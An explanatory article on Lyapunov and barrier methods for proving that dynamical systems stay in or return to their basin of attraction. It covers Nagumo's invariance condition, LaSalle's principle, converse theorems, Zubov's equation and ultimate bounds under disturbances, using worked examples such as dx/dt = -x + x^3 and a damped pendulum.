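# Lyapunov and Barrier Theorems for Keeping a System in Its Basin of Attraction

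## What does it mean for a system to stay in its basin of attraction?

A dynamical system, such as a pendulum, a power grid, or a robot run by a controller, is one whose state changes over time by a fixed rule. Many such systems return to a resting state after a small push. The basin of attraction of that resting state is the set of all starting states from which the system settles to it. Lyapunov functions and barrier functions are used to prove that a system stays inside its basin, or inside some other region that an engineer has marked as safe. Working out exactly how the system will move is usually too hard, so both methods rely instead on inequalities that a person or a computer can check over a region.

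The older of the two tools comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who defended a thesis on the stability of motion in 1892. His idea was to show that a system settles by finding a quantity, something like energy, that falls along every motion. This makes it unnecessary to work out the motion itself. Lecture notes from Caltech describe this as converting a problem about dynamics into an algebraic one. The other tool, the barrier function, got its name only in the 2000s, but the theorem it is based on dates from 1942.

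### States, equilibria and a worked example

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system now. For a pendulum, these are its angle and speed of swing. The dynamics are the rule dx/dt = f(x), which gives the rate of change at each state. (Where time moves in steps, the rule is x_next = f(x) instead.) A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start, and an equilibrium is a state with f(x) = 0, where the undisturbed system stays.

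One small system will do for most purposes:

dx/dt = -x + x^3

The state x is a single number. The right-hand side f(x) factors into x(x - 1)(x + 1), so the equilibria are 0, 1 and -1. SOWISO's *Systems of differential equations*, a University of Amsterdam course page, classifies the equilibria of the same equation by the slope of f, which is -1 + 3x^2. At 0 the slope is -1, so a small deviation shrinks, while at 1 and -1 the slope is 2, so a small deviation grows.

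The slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an equilibrium, but the sign of f determines the whole basin. Between 0 and 1, the cube of x is smaller than x, so the velocity is negative and the state falls towards 0. By symmetry, it rises towards 0 between -1 and 0. Beyond 1 and -1, the state diverges. Trajectories cannot cross, and f cannot change sign between neighbouring equilibria, so in one dimension a state cannot move past an equilibrium, as the University of Toronto's *Introduction to nonlinear systems* points out. The basin of 0 is therefore the open interval from -1 to 1, which excludes the endpoints because a state that starts at either one stays there.

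This equation happens to have an exact solution. From a start x0,

x(t)^2 = x0^2 e^(-2t) / (1 - x0^2 + x0^2 e^(-2t)).

A state that starts at 0.9 drops to about 0.60 after one unit of time and 0.10 after three. If it starts at 1.1, the denominator reaches zero at about t = 0.88 and the state goes to infinity. Most systems of interest have no such formula, which is why the theorems are needed, but here we can use it to check their results.

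When the state has two or more numbers, the basin can have a complicated shape. According to a lemma in the lecture slides *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, the basin of an asymptotically stable equilibrium (defined below) is open, connected and invariant, and trajectories form its boundary. In the worked example, these trajectories are just the two motionless points. In one of the slides' planar examples, dx1/dt = -x2 and dx2/dt = x1 + (x1^2 - 1)x2, the boundary is a closed loop, and a state that starts exactly on the loop moves around it forever.

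### Staying, returning and avoiding

People use "stable" and "safe" loosely for three different properties: staying in a set, returning to an equilibrium, and never entering an unsafe set.

A set is forward invariant (many authors write "positively invariant") if no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) uses a version of this definition that only requires a trajectory to stay in the set for as long as the solution exists. A set can therefore be forward invariant even if some trajectories in it diverge in finite time. In the worked example, the set x ≥ 1 is forward invariant by this definition, although a trajectory starting at x = 1.1 reaches infinity in less than one unit of time.

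Returning to an equilibrium involves two properties, stability and attractivity. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, a separate set of slides with the same title, calls an equilibrium stable if, for any given distance, all trajectories that start close enough always remain within that distance. An equilibrium is attractive if all trajectories that start close enough converge to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attractive. An equilibrium can be attractive without being stable. For example, if a point moves round a circle with angular velocity 1 - cos(angle), every trajectory converges to angle zero, but one that starts slightly past zero must first travel almost all the way round the circle.

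A trajectory that converges to the equilibrium stays in the basin, because each state along it is the start of a trajectory that also converges. However, it may leave a smaller chosen set on the way. For example, a damped spring with position x1 and velocity x2 follows dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = -x1 - x2, and it returns to rest from every starting state. But if it starts at position 1 with velocity 1, it first swings out to about 1.28, so it would hit a wall at 1.2. Staying in a chosen set also does not guarantee convergence to the equilibrium, as the worked example shows with a state that remains at 1.

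Avoiding unsafe states is closely tied to staying within a set. *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions* (Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as the forward invariance of a set that contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones. If such a set exists, no trajectory from the starting states can reach an unsafe one. The converse also holds, because if no trajectory reaches an unsafe state, the set of all states the trajectories visit meets the definition. Finding a suitable set may take some searching. Suppose that x ≥ 2 is unsafe and that the worked example starts somewhere between -0.5 and 0.5. The interval from -0.5 to 0.5 is forward invariant, so it shows that the system is safe. The set of all states below 2 is not forward invariant, because a trajectory from 1.5 leaves it.

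In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) apply a distinction that Leslie Lamport introduced for computer programs in 1977, between safety (bad things do not happen) and liveness (good things eventually happen). Invariance is a safety property and asymptotic stability is a liveness property. They thought control theory had given liveness far more attention than safety.

Many of the theorems need to say precisely that a state stays small if it starts small, and they usually do so with a class-K function. This is a continuous, strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0, the simplest example being α(r) = r. An equilibrium at 0 is stable exactly when some class-K function α gives |x(t)| ≤ α(|x(0)|) for all starts near enough to 0. In the worked example, α(r) = r satisfies this bound throughout the basin, since |x| never grows there. An extended class-K function has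 the same properties but also accepts negative arguments, so r^3 qualifies but r^2 does not.

### Four kinds of perturbation

So far we have assumed that nothing disturbs the system. A perturbation, or disturbance, is any influence that the nominal model f leaves out, and its effect on the basin depends heavily on its type.

The easiest case for the theory is a single displacement, after which the original dynamics resume. The system then behaves like an undisturbed one started at the landing point, so by the definition of the basin it returns if and only if that point is inside. The size of the push matters only because it affects where the state lands. From 0.3, a push of 0.8 moves the state out of the basin to 1.1, so the system doesn't return, but it does return after a 50% larger push of -1.2, which lands inside the basin at -0.9. It may still pass through unsafe states on the way back,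 which is a separate problem.

When a system is pushed repeatedly, the time between pushes matters. If the worked example is pushed from 0 to 0.6 and then by another 0.6, the second push is harmless only if the state has first fallen below 0.4, which takes about 0.54 units of time. *Safety Verification for Impulsive Systems*, by Feketa, Bogomolov and Meurer, studies systems in which regular jumps interrupt a continuous motion, including some that the jumps keep safe. In one example, the state drifts down at speed 1, a jump triples it once per period, and negative values are unsafe. With a period of 1, the state stays safe forever if it starts above 1.5, for example at 1.6, but becomes unsafe if it starts below 1.5, for example at 1.4.

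A persistent bounded disturbance is a continuing push of limited size, such as d in dx/dt = -x + x^3 + d, where |d| never exceeds a known number D. With this disturbance, the undisturbed system's basin is no longer the right set to study. If d stays at 0.1, the resting state moves from 0 to about 0.101, and its basin runs from about -1.047 to 0.946. A trajectory starting at 0.97 therefore escapes, though it would have converged to 0 without the disturbance. A large enough constant d removes the resting state near 0 and its basin. If d keeps varying, there may be no resting state, and the most one can hope for is that x eventually stays near 0.

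The dynamics themselves can also change, through wear, a wrong parameter or a new operating condition. The worked example is the case a = 1 of dx/dt = -ax + x^3. For positive a, the basin of 0 runs from -√a to √a, so if a falls to 0.25, the basin halves and a state at 0.7 is outside it without having moved. At a = 0 the basin disappears. *Hausdorff Continuity of Region of Attraction Boundary Under Parameter Variation* (Fisher and Hiskens, 2020) considers the case where both the landing point after a disturbance and the basin depend on parameters. It calls the set of parameter values for which the landing point lies inside the basin the recovery set. Its main technical result is that, for a certain class of systems, the boundary of the basin moves continuously as the parameters vary, so a small enough error in the parameters cannot make the boundary jump.

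The usual models of random noise put no limit on how hard a single push can be. Under steady noise, a run of unlucky pushes will eventually carry the worked example past 1 or -1, wherever it starts. Strictly speaking, no basin is left, so any guarantee has to be about probabilities over a stated length of time.

### Nagumo's condition

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo found a test for forward invariance that does not require solving the equations. *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem* (Eftekharinasab and Horidko, 2024) reports that Georges Bouligand had published some early results ten years before, and that Bony and Brezis each rediscovered the theorem around 1970. Ghorbal and Sogokon state it informally: a closed set (one that includes its own boundary) is forward invariant if and only if, at each boundary point, the velocity f(x) points into the set or along its edge.

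To compute with this condition, we can describe the set by a function h that is nonnegative on the set and negative outside it, so the boundary lies where h = 0. By the chain rule, h changes along a trajectory at the rate dh/dt = ∇h · f(x), where ∇h is the gradient of h, the vector of its partial derivatives. This rate depends only on the present state, so we can compute it without knowing the trajectory. The condition is then that dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

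For the worked example take the interval from -c to c and h = c^2 - x^2. Then dh/dt = 2x^2(1 - x^2), which at both endpoints equals 2c^2(1 - c^2). This is nonnegative exactly when c is at most 1. So every interval from -c to c with c ≤ 1 is forward invariant and every wider one is not, in agreement with the exact solution, and the work consisted of looking at two points. (The basin itself is open and so falls outside the theorem, but the interior of a forward invariant set is also forward invariant, which covers it.)

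Checking the boundary is enough because trajectories are continuous. A state cannot leave the region without passing through a boundary point, and its velocity there determines whether it leaves. In higher dimensions the boundary is a curve or surface with infinitely many points, so the check is no longer trivial, but it still requires only f and h, without following trajectories forever.

The theorem has assumptions that are easy to overlook. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) states the version for smooth sets, which requires that f is continuous, each start has only one solution, h is continuously differentiable, and the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary. The paper also shows that the test can give the wrong answer without the last condition. If dx/dt = -1 and the set x ≥ 0 is described by h = x^3, then dh/dt = -3x^2, which is zero at the boundary,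 so the test passes even though the state moves left at constant speed and leaves the set. With h = x, which describes the same set, dh/dt = -1 and the test correctly fails.

Uniqueness of solutions matters just as much. The equation dw/dt = -3w^(2/3), which Konda and colleagues also use, has infinitely many solutions that start from 0. The state can stay at 0 forever, or wait there for any length of time c (including none) and then leave along w = -(t - c)^3. At the boundary of the set w ≥ 0, the velocity is zero and so does not point outward, yet every solution except the one that stays at 0 forever leaves the set. Reynaud and colleagues explain that Nagumo proved that, for continuous f, the condition is equivalent to at least one solution from each starting point in the set staying in it, a property now called weak invariance. Uniqueness is needed to conclude that all solutions stay. A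 standard sufficient condition for uniqueness is that f be locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any bounded region the velocities at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Polynomials such as -x + x^3 meet this condition.

A set has no single gradient at a corner, so the test there requires the general form of the theorem. In this form, the direction of motion must lie in the contingent cone, which replaces the condition that it point "inward or along the edge". A direction v is in this cone at the point x if there are steps t_i shrinking to zero and directions v_i approaching v such that every x + t_i v_i lies in the set. For a smooth set, the cone is the half-space on the inner side of the tangent plane, so the test is the same as before.

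The general form also handles a persistent bounded disturbance d. Each state then has a set of possible velocities, one for each value of d, and a set of states is robustly invariant if all the possible velocities at every boundary point lie in the cone there. (Reynaud and colleagues credit the result to Jean-Pierre Aubin; it holds when the velocity sets are convex, closed and bounded and vary in a locally Lipschitz way.) In the worked example, the velocity at x = 0.5 is -0.375, so if |d| is at most 0.2, the possible velocities there run from -0.575 to -0.175. At x = -0.5 they run from 0.175 to 0.575. All of these point inward, so a state that starts between -0.5 and 0.5 stays there, even if an adversary chooses d moment by moment. The interval from -1 to 1 is not robustly invariant under any nonzero bound on d, because the velocity at its endpoints is zero and the slightest outward push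 moves the state out. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, formalizes this contrast by proving that a stricter kind of invariance, which allows for additive perturbations, is equivalent to a condition with a stricter cone, whose directions still lead into the interior after a slight change.

Nagumo's condition applies only at a set's boundary, so it doesn't guarantee that states inside the set converge to an equilibrium. The closed interval from -1 to 1 satisfies it even though the two endpoints never return to 0, and a set can satisfy it without containing an equilibrium. Lyapunov functions establish convergence, and their sublevel sets (all states where the function is at most some number) are also forward invariant. In *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, Blanchini and Miani (2008) also do the reverse, building Lyapunov functions from suitably chosen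 sets.

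## How does a Lyapunov function prove that a state stays and returns?

A Lyapunov function V can prove convergence, which Nagumo's condition cannot, because it defines a family of nested sets, one for each value of V. If V keeps falling, the state moves into smaller and smaller sets and approaches the equilibrium. The idea came from mechanics. In *Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen recalls the theorem, formulated by Lagrange in 1788, that a frictionless mechanical system is stable at an isolated equilibrium where its potential energy has a minimum. Lyapunov allowed V to be any function with the right properties, not just an energy.

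### Lyapunov's theorem and its proof

Choose coordinates so that the equilibrium is at 0, and let D be an open region around it. The theorem, in Schuster's version, assumes that f is locally Lipschitz on D and that V is continuously differentiable there. It also assumes that V is positive definite, meaning that V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state in D. Like h in Nagumo's test, V changes along a trajectory at the rate dV/dt = ∇V · f(x). The theorem has two parts:

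- If dV/dt ≤ 0 throughout D, the equilibrium is stable.
- If dV/dt < 0 everywhere in D except at 0, it is asymptotically stable.

To prove the first part, pick any distance ε, and then a radius r ≤ ε small enough that D contains the ball |x| ≤ r. The surface of this ball is compact (closed and bounded), so the continuous function V has a smallest value α on it, and α is positive. Take a number β between 0 and α, and consider the states in the ball with V ≤ β. A trajectory that starts at one of these states cannot leave the ball, because it would have to cross the surface, where V is at least α, and V cannot rise above its starting value, which is at most β. Since the ball is compact, the trajectory also cannot diverge in finite time, so it exists for all future time. V is continuous and zero at 0, so every state close enough to 0 has V < β. All trajectories from those states remain within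 ε of the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is stable.

For the second part, suppose V decreases strictly. It cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c ≥ 0. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay outside some small ball of radius d around 0 in which V is below c. But on the compact shell between radii d and r, dV/dt has a negative maximum, -γ. After a time t, V would be at most its starting value minus γt, which eventually drops below zero. That is impossible, so c = 0, and the state converges to the equilibrium.

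Uniqueness of solutions, which was essential for Nagumo's condition, matters less here. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) states the theorem assuming only that f is continuous. The inequality on dV/dt holds throughout a region, not only on a boundary, so it applies to every solution, even when several start from the same state.

Tedrake also works through the equation dx/dt = -x + x^3, with V = x^2/2. The derivative is

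dV/dt = x(-x + x^3) = -x^2(1 - x^2),

which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. The states with V ≤ c^2/2 form the interval |x| ≤ c, so the theorem certifies every such interval with c < 1: a state that starts in it stays in it and converges to 0. Any state strictly between -1 and 1 belongs to one of these intervals, so in this case the certified states make up the whole basin.

The proof also gives a very loose upper bound on the return time. Between |x| = 0.1 and |x| = 0.9, V falls at a rate of at least 0.0099. To bring the state from 0.9 to 0.1, V must fall from 0.405 to 0.005, which takes at most about 40 units of time. A stronger inequality, dV/dt ≤ -aV for some a > 0, gives a tighter bound because it makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(-at). It holds with a = 0.38 for |x| ≤ 0.9, which lowers the bound to about 11.6, compared with about 3 for the exact solution.

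Proving convergence from every starting state also requires V to grow without limit as |x| does. Otherwise, a sublevel set can stretch to infinity. For example, if V = x1^2/(1 + x1^2) + x2^2, the set V ≤ 1 contains the entire x1 axis, so a state could move outward near that axis forever while V kept falling.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so we can conclude nothing about the system from a V that fails them. Proving that an equilibrium is unstable requires a different theorem, due to Chetaev, which uses a function that grows along trajectories wherever it is positive near the equilibrium. In the worked example, (x - 1)^2/2 is such a function for the equilibrium at 1, because its derivative along trajectories, (x - 1)^2 x(x + 1), is positive at every other point near 1.

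### The pendulum and LaSalle's principle

A damped pendulum shows what happens when V does not fall all the time. In units where mass, length, gravity and friction all equal 1, with x1 the angle from hanging and x2 the angular velocity,

dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = -sin x1 - x2.

The natural V is the energy, E = x2^2/2 + 1 - cos x1. It is zero when the pendulum hangs still, and its derivative is

dE/dt = x2(-sin x1 - x2) + x2 sin x1 = -x2^2.

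Friction therefore removes energy only while the pendulum moves. At the top of each swing, the velocity and dE/dt are both zero, although the pendulum is not at equilibrium. So Lyapunov's theorem proves that the equilibrium is stable, but not that the pendulum converges to it.

The missing step is that the pendulum cannot stay at zero velocity unless it is hanging or upright. At any other angle, gravity accelerates it and it starts losing energy again. *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (LaSalle, 1966) generalizes this kind of argument. Krasovskii had published the principle in 1959, and LaSalle reached it independently a year later. Schuster proves it for a compact forward invariant set Ω on which dV/dt ≤ 0. Let E0 be the states in Ω where dV/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside E0 (here "invariant" means that trajectories through M lie in M at all times,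 past and future). Then every trajectory that starts in Ω approaches M.

V never rises along a trajectory in Ω and has a minimum on Ω, so it approaches some limit a. Because V is continuous, it equals a at every point to which the trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily closely. A standard lemma shows that these points form an invariant set, so V stays constant along a trajectory through any of them. Therefore dV/dt = 0 at these points, and they lie in M. This argument does not require V to be positive.

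For the pendulum, Ω can be the set of states with E ≤ c and an angle between -π and π. The pendulum has energy 2 when upright, so for c below 2 the set excludes the upright position and is compact. The only invariant set in Ω with zero velocity is the hanging position, so every trajectory that starts in Ω converges to it. With c = 1.5, for example, Ω includes every release from rest at up to 120 degrees from hanging.

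The level c must stay below 2, because at c = 2 the set would include the upright equilibrium, where a motionless pendulum stays. Above 2, the set joins up with its copies around the angles 2π, -2π and so on, where the pendulum hangs after one or more full turns. For example, a pendulum at angle 3.1, just short of upright, with an angular velocity of 0.3 towards the top, has energy 2.04. It goes over the top and comes to rest at 2π, so it leaves the region around 0 even though its energy falls the whole time.

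A better choice of V removes the need for LaSalle's principle. Schuster adds x1^2/4 + x1x2/2 to the pendulum's energy, and the derivative becomes -(x2^2 + x1 sin x1)/2. This is strictly negative for every state with an angle between -π and π, except the equilibrium. Tedrake remarks that in practice it is easier to find a V that never increases than one that always decreases.

### The commonest error

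Suppose that V is positive definite and dV/dt is negative throughout some region D. It is tempting to conclude that D belongs to the basin. The slides *Nonlinear Systems and Control* warn against this and give a counterexample, a damped spring that weakens as it stretches:

dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = -x1 + x1^3/3 - x2,

V = (3/2)x1^2 - x1^4/6 + x1x2 + x2^2.

Here dV/dt = -x1^2(1 - x1^2/3) - x2^2, which is negative throughout the strip |x1| < √3 (about 1.73), except at 0. But a spring that starts at position 1.5 with velocity 2 reaches the edge of the strip with an outward velocity of about 1.75, and the force then pushes it farther away, so it never returns. V falls from about 9.5 to 9.1 on the way, as the inequality requires, but the state still leaves because V also takes values that low at the edge of the strip.

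A trajectory cannot leave D this way if it starts in a sublevel set of V that fits inside D. For the strip, the slides set c to the smallest value of V on the boundary, which is 2.25. A trajectory that starts in the strip with V < 2.25 cannot reach the boundary without V rising, so it stays in the strip and converges. Position 1 with velocity 0.5 meets this condition, since V is about 2.08 there.

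Even then, checking that V < 2.25 is not enough, because far from the equilibrium the term -x1^4/6 makes V small again. At position 3 and velocity 0, V is zero, yet from that state the spring stretches to infinity. The set V < 2.25 consists of separate pieces, and the state must lie in the piece that contains the equilibrium. *Methods for determination and approximation of the domain of attraction*, by Kaslik, Balint and Balint, proves that if the closed piece around 0 is compact, V equals c all along its boundary, and V is positive with dV/dt negative throughout it except at 0, then the piece is forward invariant and lies in the basin. LaSalle's report has a similar corollary that allows dV/dt = 0 if M is inside the piece, and concludes that trajectories in the piece approach M.

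### Why the certified set is usually smaller than the basin

In the worked example, V = x^2/2 can certify the whole basin because the basin and the sublevel sets of V are both symmetric about 0. Kaslik and colleagues consider dx/dt = x(x - 1)(x + 2), whose basin around 0 runs from -2 to 1. With V = x^2/2, dV/dt is negative at every state in this basin except 0. But the sublevel sets are still symmetric intervals, and the largest that fits in the basin runs from -1 to 1, so V certifies only two thirds of the basin.

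In two dimensions the loss can be much greater. Megretski (2003), in *Problem Set 4 Solutions*, calls the energy estimate for the pendulum above "very poor". For a pendulum pushed from its hanging position, the estimate covers initial angular velocities up to 2, but numerical integration shows that the pendulum returns without going over the top at velocities up to about 4.3. The estimate ignores future friction, which can stop a pendulum before it reaches the top even if it starts with enough energy to go over. Megretski's alternative V equals |x1| + |x2| when angle and velocity have the same sign, and the larger of |x1| and |x2| otherwise. This function has corners, so the theorem above does not cover it, but one can check directly that no trajectory crosses its level sets outward below the value π. The certified region is a hexagon with an area of 3π^2, or about 29.6, compared with 16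 for the energy estimate, and it covers initial angular velocities up to 3.14.

Some of the loss can also come from how the sign of dV/dt is checked. For the planar system in the previous section whose basin ends at a closed loop, the slides use V = 1.5x1^2 - x1x2 + x2^2. A quick bound on dV/dt inside a circle certifies the region V < 0.618, and a more careful bound raises the level to 0.803. Plotting the curve where dV/dt = 0 allows a level of about 2.25. With the same V, the last region has more than three and a half times the area of the first.

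By LaSalle's principle, any compact forward invariant set inside D can serve as the certified region, even if it is not a sublevel set, provided that 0 is the only place in D where a trajectory can stay with dV/dt = 0. In another of the slides' examples, dV/dt is negative (again except at 0) in the strip |x1 + x2| ≤ 1, and the largest sublevel set that fits in the strip is V ≤ 1. But the set where V ≤ 10 and |x1 + x2| ≤ 1 is also forward invariant, and it has about four times the area. Trajectories can't leave it through the level curve, because V is decreasing there, or through the strip's edges, because the velocity never points outward along the parts where V ≤ 10.

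### Converse theorems and Zubov's equation

*Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) traces how mathematicians settled whether an asymptotically stable equilibrium must have a Lyapunov function. Lyapunov answered this for linear systems dx/dt = Ax. For any positive definite matrix Q, the equation A^T P + PA = -Q has a positive definite solution P exactly when the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and V = x^T Px is then a Lyapunov function. Linear systems are a rare case in which a general method for constructing V exists. The linear part of the worked example is dx/dt = -x, so Q = 1 gives P = 1/2 and hence the example's V = x^2/2.

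For nonlinear systems, José Luis Massera gave the first converse theorem for asymptotic stability in 1949, assuming that f is continuously differentiable. His function adds up the state's distance from equilibrium over the whole of its future:

V(x) = ∫ α(|x(t)|) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, along the trajectory that starts at x,

where α is a suitable function, zero only at zero, that makes the integral finite. As time passes, less of the future remains, so V falls at the rate α(|x|). In 1956 Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil, who had submitted their papers within eight weeks of each other, showed that an infinitely differentiable V exists even when f is only continuous. Kurzweil's version covers the whole basin and does not need unique solutions. Where several trajectories start from one state, it takes the supremum of the integral over all of them.

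We have the exact solution for the worked example, so we can compute the integral, which for α(r) = r^2 is V = -(1/2) ln(1 - x^2). This function goes to infinity at 1 and -1, so each sublevel set stops short of the edge. For example, V ≤ 1 gives |x| ≤ 0.93 and V ≤ 2 gives |x| ≤ 0.991. More generally, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* that, under mild conditions on the integrand, the integral is finite exactly on the basin and grows without limit towards its edge. No set V ≤ c with finite c therefore contains the whole basin.

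The Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov avoided the infinity by rescaling, for example with W = 1 - e^(-V), which turns infinity into 1. By Zubov's theorem, an open set containing the equilibrium is exactly the basin if and only if there are continuous functions W and Ψ on it that satisfy

∇W · f(x) = -Ψ(x)(1 - W(x)),

where W(0) = 0, W lies strictly between 0 and 1 at every other state, W tends to 1 at the edge of the set, and Ψ is positive definite. (W and Ψ must also stay above some positive number outside any small ball around 0.) For the worked example, W = x^2 and Ψ = 2x^2 solve the equation, since dW/dt = -2x^2(1 - x^2). The set where W < 1 is the interval from -1 to 1, which is the basin with nothing missing. An ordinary Lyapunov function only has to satisfy an inequality, so there are many of them and most give too small a set. Zubov's equation fixes the rate of decrease at every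 state, and that is why it can locate the edge.

None of these theorems gives an explicit formula for a Lyapunov function. Evaluating Massera's integral at a state requires knowing the trajectory from that state, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. Kaslik and colleagues make the same objection to Zubov's theorem. Once Ψ is chosen, the standard way to construct W uses the solutions of the system, and so presupposes knowledge of the basin. Kellett reports that the freedom to choose Ψ has led to useful constructions in many cases, but Megretski notes that elementary functions cannot express the exact boundary of the pendulum's basin. The converse theorems do guarantee that a V exists if the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so in that case a search that finds none either covered the wrong functions or ended too early.

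Kaslik and colleagues construct V without solving the system when f has a power series and the linear part of the system is stable and diagonalizable. They compute the power series of V at 0 term by term from the coefficients of f. For dx/dt = x(x - 1)(x + 2), this series converges only between -1 and 1, but a second series centred at -0.9 converges from -2 to 0.2. Together they cover the interval from -2 to 1. V goes to infinity at both ends, so this interval is the whole basin. For most systems, one can compute only finitely many terms. The resulting polynomials are still Lyapunov functions near the equilibrium, but the region where they work may not extend to the edge of the basin.

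The other way is to solve Zubov's equation approximately on a computer. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that W suits this better than V because W stays bounded and extends beyond the basin. *Data-Driven Domain of Attraction Estimation via Convergent Koopman-Zubov Approximation* (2026) estimates the function from data. An approximate W may violate the inequalities somewhere, so it proves nothing until they are checked over the whole region.

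## How large a disturbance can a basin withstand?

A Lyapunov function that falls strictly has some decrease to spare. A disturbance may push V up, but the state still moves inward as long as the undisturbed dynamics pull V down harder. To compare the two, write the disturbed system as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(t, x),

where the disturbance g may depend on time and on the state. V then changes at the rate ∇V · f + ∇V · g. The first term is the decrease from the previous section, and the second is at most |∇V| times |g|.

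The result depends on whether the disturbance g is zero at the equilibrium. If it is, as with a slightly wrong friction coefficient, the equilibrium stays where it was and the state can still converge to it exactly. If it isn't, as with wind or a constant load, the state cannot stay at the equilibrium, and one can prove at most an ultimate bound, which is a distance from the equilibrium within which the state eventually remains.

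### Disturbances that vanish at the equilibrium

Suppose that within distance r of the equilibrium there are positive constants c1 to c4 with

- c1|x|^2 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2|x|^2,
- ∇V · f(x) ≤ -c3|x|^2,
- |∇V(x)| ≤ c4|x|.

A converse theorem in Schuster's slides guarantees such a V near any exponentially stable equilibrium if f is continuously differentiable with bounded derivatives. (Exponentially stable means that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(-λt), for some λ > 0.)

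Suppose the disturbance g satisfies |g| ≤ γ|x|, where γ is a constant and |x| is the distance from equilibrium. Then dV/dt ≤ -(c3 - c4γ)|x|^2, so V still decreases if γ < c3/c4. Every state with V ≤ c1r^2 lies within distance r of the equilibrium, so trajectories from these states stay within that distance and converge to the equilibrium itself, as they would without the disturbance.

For the worked example with V = x^2/2, the constants are c1 = c2 = 1/2, c4 = 1 and c3 = 1 - r^2, so the condition becomes γ < 1 - r^2. With an error of up to 20% of |x|, every trajectory that starts with |x| < √0.8, or about 0.894, converges. This bound cannot be improved, because the error g = 0.2x changes the dynamics to -0.8x + x^3, whose basin is |x| < √0.8.

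Exponential stability matters here because a small disturbance can destabilize an equilibrium that is only asymptotically stable. For example, 0 is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of dx/dt = -x^3, but nearby states approach it more slowly than any exponential. Adding the disturbance 0.01x, which vanishes at 0, makes 0 unstable and creates new equilibria at 0.1 and -0.1. A disturbance must shrink as fast as |x|^3 near 0 to be harmless to this system.

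### The ultimate bound theorem

Now let g be any disturbance with |g| ≤ δ. Khalil, in *Nonlinear Control*, gives the standard theorem for this case, and Sambuz's *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems*, a set of slides to accompany the book, includes the proof. With the same constants as before,

dV/dt ≤ -c3|x|^2 + c4δ|x|.

Near the equilibrium the second term is the larger one, because |x| shrinks more slowly than |x|^2. Far enough out, the first term wins. To find out how far, pick a number θ between 0 and 1 and reserve the fraction θ of the decrease for cancelling the disturbance. This is enough whenever |x| is at least

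μ = c4δ/(θc3),

and there dV/dt ≤ -(1 - θ)c3|x|^2.

The rest is a matter of fitting sets inside one another. The ball |x| ≤ μ, where V may rise, lies inside the sublevel set V ≤ c2μ^2. That set in turn lies inside the ball of radius b = μ√(c2/c1). If c2μ^2 < c1r^2, then V falls everywhere between the small sublevel set and the larger one V ≤ c1r^2. A trajectory that starts in the larger set therefore cannot leave it. It reaches the smaller set in finite time and never leaves that one either. In terms of the disturbance, the condition is

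δ < (c3/c4) √(c1/c2) θr,

and the ultimate bound is

b = (c4/c3) √(c2/c1) δ/θ.

The bound is proportional to δ and does not depend on where the state started. Until the state reaches it, |x(t)| is at most √(c2/c1) e^(-at)|x(0)| with a = (1 - θ)c3/(2c2). So a θ close to 1 gives the largest tolerable disturbance and the smallest bound, but the guaranteed approach to that bound is very slow. Grüne, in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, calls this trade-off between convergence rate and robustness typical.

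Because the theorem uses only the size of g, it covers the worst disturbance of that size and can overestimate the effect of a particular one. Schuster applies the method to dx/dt = -x + δ sin t and finds that, for any distance greater than δ, the state ends up within that distance of the origin. The exact solution settles into an oscillation of amplitude δ/√2, about 30% smaller than δ. A constant disturbance of δ, however, would bring the state to δ.

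### The worked example and its limit

For dx/dt = -x + x^3 + d with |d| ≤ D, we can skip V and use Nagumo's condition directly. At the right endpoint of the interval |x| ≤ c, the velocity is at most -c + c^3 + D, and the left endpoint is its mirror image. The interval is therefore robustly invariant exactly when

c - c^3 ≥ D.

The left side is largest at c = 1/√3, or about 0.577, where it equals 2/(3√3), about 0.385. If D is larger than this, no interval centred on 0 is robustly invariant. If D is smaller, a range of intervals is, and at D = 0.2, for example, c can be anything from about 0.209 to 0.879. The state moves inward whenever |x| is between those two values, so from any start with |x| < 0.879 it approaches the interval |x| ≤ 0.209, however d varies.

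| Bound D on the disturbance | Starts covered | State ends within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \|x\| < 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | \|x\| < 0.946 | 0.101 |
| 0.2 | \|x\| < 0.879 | 0.209 |
| 0.3 | \|x\| < 0.786 | 0.339 |
| 0.38 | \|x\| < 0.630 | 0.523 |

As D grows, the certified starts shrink and the final interval widens, until the two meet at 0.577.

The general theorem gives the same threshold. With the constants above, its condition is δ < θr(1 - r^2), and the right side approaches 0.385 when r = 0.577 and θ approaches 1. The theorem's ultimate bound is looser, about 0.3 at δ = 0.2, because c3 describes the slowest decrease in the interval, which occurs at the outer edge. Once the state is within 0.3, we can apply the theorem again with r = 0.3, which gives a bound of 0.22, and then with r = 0.22, which gives 0.21. Repeating this brings the bound down to 0.209.

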